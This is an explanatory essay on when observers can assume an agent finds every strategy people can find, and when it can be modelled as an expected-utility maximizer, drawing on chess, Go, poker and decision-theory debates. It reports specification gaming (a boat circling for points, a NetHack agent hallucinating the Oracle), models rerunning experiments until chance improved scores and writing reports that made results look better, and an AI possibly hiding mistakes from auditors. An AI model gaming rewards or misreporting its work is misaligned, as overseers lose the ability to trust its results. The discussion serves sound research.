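Suppose the observer thinks that move X wins 60% of the time. Move Z wins 30% of the time, or 90% if it has a hidden resource, such as a sacrifice that the observer can't see. The observer is 80% sure that the agent is efficient here. An efficient agent plays Z when the resource exists and X when it doesn't, while an inefficient one picks at random among 20 moves. The agent then plays Z.

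Imagine 10,000 positions like this one, and suppose the resource exists in 5% of them. The agent is efficient in 8,000 and plays Z in the 400 of those that have the resource. In the other 2,000 it picks at random, so it plays Z in 100, of which five have the resource. Z therefore appears 500 times, and the resource exists in 405 of these cases, or 81%. The expected winning chance after Z is

$$0.81\times 0.9+0.19\times 0.3\approx 0.79$$

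The result depends heavily on how likely the resource was before the agent moved:

| Prior chance of the resource | Times the agent plays Z, in 10,000 | Winning chance after Z | Confidence that the agent is efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 79% | 80% |
| 1% | 180 | 57% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 108 | 35% | 7% |

If the observer's prior that the agent is efficient is 5%, the agent's expected winning chance after the surprising move Z is higher than the 60% the observer expected from X. If the prior is 1%, the chance is slightly lower than 60%, and the observer should now think that the agent is more likely inefficient than efficient. The two chances are equal when the prior is about 1.2%.

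If $r$ is the prior chance of the resource, the odds that the agent is efficient change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{efficient}\mid Z)}{P(\text{not efficient}\mid Z)}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{r}{1/20}$$

The move lowers the observer's confidence in the agent if $r$ is below one in 20, the rate at which an agent moving at random would choose Z.

An imitator like RandomBlue would also play Z in 5% of positions if the prior were 5%. But its choice is unrelated to the resource, so its winning chance after Z is only 33%, compared with 79% for the agent. This adds an average of about 2.3 percentage points to the agent's advantage per position, and such differences can decide who wins over a whole game.

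Real agents don't make mistakes at random. Suppose the agent has a known weakness that would make it play Z a quarter of the time if it isn't efficient. With a prior of 5%, seeing Z lowers the observer's confidence in the agent's efficiency from 80% to 44%, and the expected winning chance after Z is 58%. If an older version of KataGo ignores a threatened ring of stones, someone who has studied the ring attack should conclude that it has made a mistake, even though KataGo plays far better than they do.

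The outcome provides more evidence. In the original example with a prior of 5%, a win after Z should raise the observer's confidence from 80% to 92%, and a loss should lower it to 37%. An observer who updates this way can respect the agent's surprising moves and still find out that it isn't efficient.

The starting confidence should also depend on the agent. The same reader on Arbital suggested that when Google Maps seems to suggest a stupid route, people should assume about a 40% chance that the route really is stupid. When a modern chess engine's move looks stupid to an ordinary player, the player should put that chance close to zero.

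### What the assumption requires

The strategy must be available to the agent. In one version of the board game Diplomacy, players may not talk to each other, so a program makes no mistake by not negotiating an alliance. Similarly, a person who suggests a plan for an AI may overlook that the AI has no internet access, money or legal right to sign a contract.

The agent must also have any information that people could use to find a better strategy. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. A spectator who saw the whole board could still improve many of its moves, because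 Obscuro has to choose them without knowing where the enemy pieces are.

Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect player of this game should sometimes lose to an opponent that moves at random. Such a player occasionally leaves its king open to an early queen attack that it can't see coming. A single loss is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. Obscuro, however, won 1,000 games in a row against a random opponent.

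The strategy must also be worth more than the computing needed to find it. When Zhang and Sandholm doubled Obscuro's thinking time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second per move, the slower version scored 56.4% against the faster one. When they doubled it from 8 to 16 seconds, the slower version scored only 52.3%. If a win is worth $10, the second improvement is worth 23 cents a game, and an agent should forgo the extra computing if it costs more than that. The assumption is therefore safest when much is at stake and a person can find the strategy in a few minutes.

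Finally, the observer must know what the agent is trying to achieve. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its training rewarded points, and it scored about 20% more than human players did. An observer who thought its goal was to win the race could have named a strategy that seemed better. Some goals are harder to identify, and an observer who is free to invent a goal for the agent can make any behaviour look efficient.

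### Why the best strategy can still lose

An agent that chooses the best available strategy may still fail, because every available strategy may be poor. For example, a chess engine that starts without some of its pieces can lose even if it plays the best available moves.

In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played versions of Leela, the open-source chess engine, and had at least 90 minutes each per game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela played most games without one of its rooks. It won 18 of the 31 games it played this way, drew eight and lost five. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, while some players lost with 90% to 92%.

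The five defeats show that Leela's opponents played well enough to keep most of the advantage of an extra rook, but not that anyone could have chosen better moves for Leela. To prove that Leela wasn't efficient, someone would have to take its side of the board and name moves that did better.

The size of the handicap, the opponent's strength and the time limit determine how much good play can achieve. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2400 should score 50% against Leela without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 should do the same against Leela without a knight. Leela also played fast games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing nine. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela's performance rating was about 2909 in these games and 2321 in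 Jerusalem.

In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of its opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed to win a $300 prize for scoring more than half the points. Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, eventually won it by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. He said earlier practice against Leela without its queen had helped him.

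These games also show how a bad-looking move can have a hidden merit. When Leela starts a queen or a rook down, it would probably lose against perfect play whatever it did, so it needs moves that lead human opponents to make mistakes. The grandmaster Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less here than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often sacrifices further pawns for this reason. An ordinary engine evaluates positions as if the opponent will find every correct reply, so its evaluation drops after such a sacrifice, and a person relying on it might call the sacrifice a mistake.

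Leela may still make one error that people can predict. It plays as though its opponent is strong enough to score 50%, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly. Someone who knew that the opponent was much weaker could advise it to play on. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall, according to Leela Chess Zero because weaker players accepted these draws. The advice depends on knowing the opponent's strength, so this may be a case of side information that Leela lacks but could use.

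### Strategies that surprised the experts

The best evidence that a learning system can find what people have found comes from Go. Go players have spent centuries refining joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to DeepMind's first champion Go program, AlphaGo, learned for 40 days by playing against itself. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, as saying that AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played, then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players now study these new sequences.

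A smaller experiment had a similar result. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Researchers trained a program, M-FOS, to influence how its opponent learns. M-FOS discovered extortion, a strategy that rewards the opponent for cooperating but keeps the larger share of the gains. Theorists had described such strategies only about ten years earlier, and M-FOS had no information about their work.

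Other systems succeeded with strategies that experts had rejected. Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet thousands of dollars when only one or two hundred were at stake. Professionals had avoided such bets, partly because they associated them with bad players. By the calculation above, a move that bad players often make should lower an observer's confidence in the agent. But Libratus kept winning, even though its opponents received a list of all its hands at the end of each day. Professionals now make large bets much more often.

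Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy without talking, built fleets when it played Germany, while people playing Germany usually rely on armies. This left its border with France weakly defended, but most French players didn't attack, because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks that experienced players could raise their average results by copying the strategy. He is reluctant to do so himself, because it could ruin a game that would otherwise have gone well. An observer who prefers steady results may therefore think an agent is making a mistake when it is correctly pursuing the highest average result.

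In some of the collection's 26 cases, a learning system misses a good strategy, though the cases are all surprising ones and so can't show how often this happens. In one, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent found a glitch that put a crafting table in its inventory without its having made one. It received the reward for the table but couldn't use the table to make a pickaxe, so it missed the larger rewards that came later. Any experienced player could have named a strategy that would have earned the agent more reward. Another version of the agent, which had first learned from the opening minutes of human games, avoided the problem.

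A strategy can also remain undiscovered until an agent searches better. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then sometimes looked like the Oracle, and the reward program counted this as success. Earlier algorithms trained on the game hadn't found this strategy. The researchers suspect their agent found it because it explored more thoroughly.

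### Strategies that current models missed

AI research is a harder test, because there is no fixed list of moves to search through when looking for a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. People had recently found one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it.

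Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. It also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for that. According to Owen and Bye, Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports made the results look more impressive than they were.

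The human method was a demanding comparison because researchers publish the ideas that work, so the experiment compared each model's attempt with one success out of many human attempts. A typical researcher might not have found the method with the same budget either. But the assumption is that an agent finds every strategy that people can find, and both models missed this one.

Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still didn't match it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. So an agent may know the strategy an observer would suggest and still fail to carry it out.

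The same models did much better on a task with quicker feedback. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on training a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. These two models ranked in the opposite order in Epoch AI's results.

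Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its code. The stronger models repeated tests that had given unclear results and returned to ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the recipe. Prime Intellect cautions that the results vary a lot between runs.

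*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a new record in another speed contest, training an image classifier on a single chip. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that when researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, the agents did all the engineering without help but couldn't make substantial progress on the questions. Current models can thus be close to the best human strategies on one research task and far from them on another, so efficiency in a speed contest shouldn't be taken as evidence of efficiency in open-ended research.

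### Planning for the worst and forecasting

People who plan for safety often assume that an agent will find any harmful strategy they can think of. This can be sensible even if the assumption is probably false. Suppose a company plans to train an agent to run a warehouse by rewarding it for each box it ships. An engineer notices that the agent could get more reward by shipping half-empty boxes. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it will discover this, which would cost the company $200,000. The expected loss is $40,000, so she should change the reward if doing so costs $5,000. At that price, the change is worth making as long as the chance of discovery is above 2.5%.

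Now suppose she finds 30 such flaws, and the agent has a 20% chance of finding each one. She should plan as if the agent will find all of them. But if somebody asks what will happen without any changes, she should forecast that it will find about six. Using the planning assumption as a forecast would overstate the number fivefold.

The assumption is cautious only when the agent's skill would do harm. Suppose the company also relies on the agent to reroute deliveries when a road closes, because any human manager would think of it. The assumption is then optimistic, and it is safer to assume that the agent will miss some strategies people can find. This is also true of a plan that depends on AI systems inventing new safety methods, given how Epoch AI's two models did. This is one way to understand Christiano's remark that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

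A plan that covers every strategy people can name may still miss one that an agent finds. Nobody knew about the NetHack trick until the researchers' agent used it, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that people should never assume an environment is free of such loopholes. A planner who has fixed all 30 flaws in the warehouse should still expect that a capable agent may find another.

Even in the worst case, the agent may not achieve its goal. Leela needs a much weaker opponent to win when it starts without a rook, and it does worse when its opponents have more time. A planner can likewise assume that an agent will choose its best available strategy, then ask how much that strategy could achieve with the agent's resources and permissions. If the warehouse agent can't spend more than $1,000 without approval, even its best strategy for overspending may do little damage.

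A forecast should instead start from the agent's record on similar tasks, with similar tools and time. When a current chess engine plays an ordinary player, its record justifies near-certainty that it will avoid any mistake the player can see. In October 2026, Epoch AI's results justified much less confidence in a language model inventing a training method. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so such forecasts need frequent revision.

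## When to model an agent as an expected-utility maximizer

Assuming that an agent will find every strategy people can find rules out many predictions, but it rarely picks out one. To get a definite prediction, an observer can go further and treat the agent as an expected-utility maximizer. The observer gives it one probability function and one utility function, then calculates what it would choose. Yudkowsky defends this step in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. His argument has four steps:

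1. If no single probability function and utility function fit an agent's choices, it will sometimes act in ways that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Strong and general optimization, such as long training on many tasks, removes losses that are cheap to detect.
3. Any incoherence that people could predict is cheap to detect, so a thoroughly optimized agent won't have it.
4. People should therefore reason about such an agent as if it were coherent.

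### Paying to end up in the same place

Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with a variant of an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. They pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 for another to San Jose, and $50 for a third back to Berkeley. They are now back where they started with $150 less, and the same preferences may lead them to repeat the trip.

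Each ride makes sense alone, but no utility function fits all three. San Francisco would need a higher utility than Berkeley, San Jose higher than San Francisco, and Berkeley higher than San Jose. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The passenger is clearly worse off only if they consistently care about money, or about something money can buy.

A less obvious case is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. In Yudkowsky's version, some people choose between gambles 1A and 1B, and others choose between 2A and 2B:

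| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | $1 million | Yes |
| 1B | 90% | $5 million | |
| 2A | 10% | $1 million | |
| 2B | 9% | $5 million | Yes |

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, and let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of the two prizes. Choosing 1A over 1B requires $u_1>0.9\,u_5$. Choosing 2B over 2A requires $0.09\,u_5>0.1\,u_1$, and multiplying both sides by ten gives $0.9\,u_5>u_1$, which contradicts the first inequality.

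To turn this into a loss, suppose two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays on 90 to 99, and 2B pays on 91 to 99. A switch determines which gamble the player gets, and it starts at A. The player prefers 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B.

The first die then gives the tens digit. If it isn't 9, both gambles pay nothing and the player has wasted a penny. If it is 9, A now pays $1 million for certain and B pays $5 million with 90% probability. These are gambles 1A and 1B, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, the player ends up one or two cents poorer than if they had left the switch alone.

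A player who knew the second offer was coming could refuse the first. They would lose no money but would be left with gamble 2A, which they like less than 2B.

### What optimization removes and what it leaves

An agent that has paid for circular taxi rides may notice the waste and change its habits. If it doesn't, its programmers may notice, or a training process that rewards saving money may make the rides less common. Nobody has to know coherence theorems, because the missing $150 is enough to show that something is wrong.

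Whether a loss is worth removing depends on its size and on the cost of finding it. Suppose checking a purchase against earlier ones costs an agent a tenth of a cent, and each kind of loop would arise once in 1,000 purchases. The taxi circle would then cost an average of 15 cents per purchase, so the check is worth making. The Allais switch would cost about a thousandth of a cent per purchase, so the agent does better by leaving its preferences inconsistent. With millions of dollars at stake, however, the same player might pay thousands to move the switch, which would make the check worthwhile for that loop too.

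Full coherence requires more computation than any physical agent can do. Suppose somebody asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely the statement and a certain lemma are to both be true. The agent sees that the lemma would help to prove the statement and answers 50%. No single probability function allows both answers, although the agent would raise its first answer as soon as it thought of the lemma.

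Yudkowsky therefore claims only that people won't be able to predict a specific, large violation in advance. This is the idea of efficiency applied to coherence, and he gives several ways it could fail:

- Some incoherence may be harmless. If it never costs the agent anything, optimization has no reason to remove it. People might then be able to predict it, but they couldn't use it to make the agent lose anything.
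- An agent may be powerful without being thoroughly optimized. Developers could run a fixed set of algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and stop the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky put the chance that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization at 75%.
- Some unknown theory of decisions may be better than expected utility.

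For these reasons, he advises against any method of building safe AI that depends on the AI becoming coherent, unless it has further safeguards.

### Unpredictable violations are still violations

The argument's last step is its weakest. Arbital describes it as implicit and reports no relevant case where it fails, but whether it holds depends on what the observer wants to know.

Suppose an agent ranks 100 goods and chooses the higher-ranked of any two, except in 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs, where it chooses the lower. An observer who knows the ranking but not the exceptions can do no better than to treat the agent as coherent, which correctly predicts 99% of its choices.

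But someone who can question a copy of the agent can check all 4,950 pairs and find the exceptions. If the agent chooses the tenth good over the first, there will usually be a good ranked between them that completes a loop of trades like the taxi rides. So it is reasonable to treat the agent as coherent when predicting its ordinary purchases, but not when deciding whether an opponent could cheat it. The attack on KataGo exploited an error that had existed for years before anyone identified it.

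The step also leaves out what the agent wants. Even a proof that an agent was perfectly coherent wouldn't identify its utility function, which the observer needs to calculate what it will do.

### Does every violation expose the agent to a loss?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines a simple version of the argument with three premises: an agent can be exploited if it violates any axiom of expected-utility theory, advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and knowing that an AI acts like an expected-utility maximizer helps people predict it. He rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions are worth keeping.

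The first premise concerns a standard theorem, which proves that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The taxi passenger violates this.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both gambles. The usual choices in the Allais paradox violate this.
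- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent prefers B to some gambles between A and C, and prefers other such gambles to B.

Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent violates continuity by preferring a certain $50 to $100 with any risk of death, however small. It also prefers $99.99 to $50, so it would give up a cent of the $100 to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. This may seem excessive, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets some extra safety for its cent.

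Bales suggests that a modeller could use an existing theory that doesn't require continuity, or assume continuity to keep the model manageable. Assuming continuity seems to do little harm to most predictions, since it matters only when an agent treats some outcome as infinitely worse than another.

Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, argued that completeness is a more serious problem. Suppose a person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

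A trader might try to exploit this gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that the person can avoid this by never choosing something they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This policy never requires them to act against a preference if their preferences contain no loops and they can foresee the trades.

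Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness still succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour. But an observer who treats a person with such gaps as an expected-utility maximizer can wrongly expect an extra dollar to settle a choice, and can overlook how a choice may depend on earlier offers. The person above refuses the egg alone, but someone who had owned only the album from the start might accept it.

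Thornley also objected that people often cite "coherence theorems" that don't exist. No theorem proves that every agent who can't be modelled as an expected-utility maximizer is open to a sure loss. The standard theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch-book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied by proving a small theorem of this kind. If an agent has a definite price for every swap and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences must be transitive. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that requiring a definite price for every swap already assumes completeness.

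### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Developers, competition between systems and AI-assisted research will all tend to make AI systems more competent. Bales thinks these pressures will reduce exploitability, which seems to be a form of incompetence, but doubts that they will eliminate it.

He gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's preferences can be transitive even though the board's are circular. If the company has adopted X, a majority will vote to replace it with Z, then Z with Y, and then Y with X. If every change costs $10,000, the board will have spent $30,000 to return to its original plan.

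Many companies still use majority voting despite fierce competition. Bales infers that such exploitation is rarely a problem in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. A rule against reopening settled questions would also stop the loop, much as Thornley's policy does, without making the board's preferences transitive.

An AI may gain little by satisfying every axiom of expected utility theory. Others can exploit an inconsistent preference only if they know about it, want to take advantage of it and have something suitable to trade. Even a perfectly coherent agent can lose to fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market, so an opponent who fails to build a money pump can try one of these methods instead.

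Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that the AI could have used for something else, such as learning more about the stock market. Even approximating expected utilities closely takes computing power. And an AI with circular preferences that builds a coherent successor has to drop one of those preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will sometimes pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider worse than useless.

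Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He does not reject the claim that optimization will push advanced AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. Since such AI will work among humans, it might become immune to the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out.

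This weaker claim is close to what Yudkowsky defended, because it is relative to what people can do. It doesn't cover exploitation by other AI systems, which may be able to test millions of trades or read the agent's code.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Even if an AI satisfied every axiom, an observer might learn nothing from this. Shah made the point with a simple construction. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ a possible action, and define

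$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would in fact do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

We can define a utility function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the agent does. A robot that twitches at random maximizes such a function, and so does a program that always picks the option labelled "A". The taxi passenger's behaviour also fits a utility function if we suppose that they wanted a round trip.

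Shah was objecting to the argument that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous because it must maximize expected utility and would therefore pursue some goal by gathering resources and resisting interference. The twitching robot does neither, and a more useful agent needn't either. For example, a trading program could give a utility of 1 to the most profitable legal trade and 0 to everything else. It would maximize expected utility without ever breaking the law to make more money.

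One commenter replied that training would remove the strange utility functions, because a training process that grades results will give a lower score to any agent that wastes energy going in circles, even if the agent values going in circles. Another commenter answered that this supplies the premise Shah had said was missing. We can then predict that the agent will care about results, but we base that prediction on how its developers trained it, not on the theorem.

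The model does exclude some behaviour once the observer decides what counts as the same option. Suppose an agent makes a strict choice between every two of several options. If it is coherent, one ranking must explain all its choices:

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns of choices | Patterns that fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million |

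If an observer sees an agent choose the first of ten options over the second, the second over the third, and so on, those nine choices are enough to predict the other 36 choices between pairs. But if Berkeley before the taxi rides and Berkeley afterwards count as different options, the observer can't predict anything, because no option comes up twice.

Deciding what counts as the same option takes judgement. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considered defining preferences over states of the world at a single moment. This excludes the taxi circle, but it also excludes some reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether the writer succeeded. Defining preferences over whole histories allows this goal but makes every sequence of actions coherent again. The taxi passenger,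 for example, never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the trip.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that a pressure can matter even if it rules out no behaviour. An observer may be able to explain an agent's behaviour as coherent even when the preferences behind it conflict. For example, one couple may sit in a parked car because they are happy there, and another because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The two cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably move once the couple agrees.

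In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user pays $6 a week and can't use the morning classes they paid to add. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it just wants a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently each time, then it, its developers and its users all have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

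Grace expects the result to resemble the original agent with less internal conflict. If an agent values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and the pressure may not affect an agent without anything like preferences at all.

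In a comment under Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what it means for a real agent to have such internal preferences. When Grace tried to define them, she relied on what the agent tends to do, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game. Health points are clearly related to health, and players die when their points run out, but a doctor couldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Another commenter answered that a rough score of this kind would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed and compared this to how economists use utilities.

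Shah and Grace disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both accept that if an agent already has weak or conflicting goals, coherence gives it some reason to pursue them more consistently. Shah objected to an earlier step in the argument, the inference that an agent must have goals because it is intelligent. He thinks people will probably build AI with goals, but his reasons depend on how and why they build it.

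### Are current models' errors systematic or random?

If an AI reliably pursued a goal that its developers didn't intend, its failures should tend to point the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models by asking them the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

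Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. The share of the error due to variance is called error-incoherence. For example, if the correct answer is 100:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
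| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In every task, errors became more random as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones still had more random errors, although they were about equally accurate.

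Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of errors that were random fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that bias could come to dominate in AI whose developers reward the wrong thing.

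*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this conclusion, objecting that the "Hot Mess" paper switches between a technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero, but few people would call it a coherent agent. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the "Hot Mess" paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence."

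Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8. Its answers vary much less, but its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models would also fit the results. A further reason for caution is that the models all date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

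The main limitation of the results for the question of expected utility is that an agent can answer consistently without having coherent preferences, and vice versa. A passenger whose circular preferences lead them to take the same three taxis every day is completely predictable, while an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good options is unpredictable but may be perfectly coherent. The results are therefore much more relevant to whether a model reliably aims at the right target than to whether one utility function fits its choices.

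A more direct test is to ask a model to choose between every pair of options in a list and count the loops, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it chose at random, about a quarter of all groups of three would form a loop, since two of the eight patterns are circular. A model with far fewer loops has something closer to a ranking. The tester should repeat each question with the options in the opposite order, because a model that always picks the first one shows no preference between them. The tester should also check whether the ranking predicts what the model does during a task.

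The 2024 consistency checks on language models gave clearer evidence about beliefs. The probabilities o1-mini assigned to an event and its negation often didn't add up to 100%, so no single probability function could fit its forecasts.

Observers can also reduce a model's random errors by averaging its answers. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging $E$ of o4-mini's answers to a question divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. In the last row of the table, averaging ten answers would reduce the error from 200 to 110. An observer who can average answers doesn't need to know anything about the subject to improve on the model's single answers, so those answers aren't efficient relative to that observer. Averaging isn't possible for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

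### When the model is worth using

Expected-utility calculations are most useful when an observer knows the agent's goal from evidence other than its behaviour. The rules of chess provide this evidence for a chess engine. Records of what developers rewarded in training can also provide it, though rewards don't always produce the goal the developers intended. If the observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, they should use some of the agent's choices to estimate its utilities and others to test those estimates.

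The agent should also be in a domain where developers optimized it thoroughly. Training can't cover every situation, and an agent that behaves coherently in familiar ones may not behave coherently in others. For example, the Chomp program that played perfectly against itself still made mistakes in positions reached by random moves. A broadly trained agent might remain coherent in unfamiliar situations, but people may have little idea what it values there.

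Finally, the prediction should depend on a large loss that is easy to detect. Suppose a company has trained an AI on millions of purchases to keep total costs low, and each late delivery costs the company $1,000. One supplier charges $10,000 and delivers late half the time, so its expected cost is $10,500. Another charges $12,000 and is never late. An observer can confidently predict that the AI will choose the first supplier, because the second would cost $1,500 more on average.

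If the punctual supplier charged $10,520 instead, the model would still rank the first supplier higher, but only by $20. An AI that put the chance of a late delivery at 53% rather than 50% would choose the punctual supplier, so the observer shouldn't rely on the prediction.

The model helps even less in predicting whether the AI would hide a costly mistake from the company's auditors. That depends on whether the AI cares about the company's costs, its own score or being honest. Its record of choosing suppliers fits all three, so an observer who assumes the AI is coherent still can't tell which it cares about. The company could learn more by giving it a chance to hide a mistake in a realistic test.
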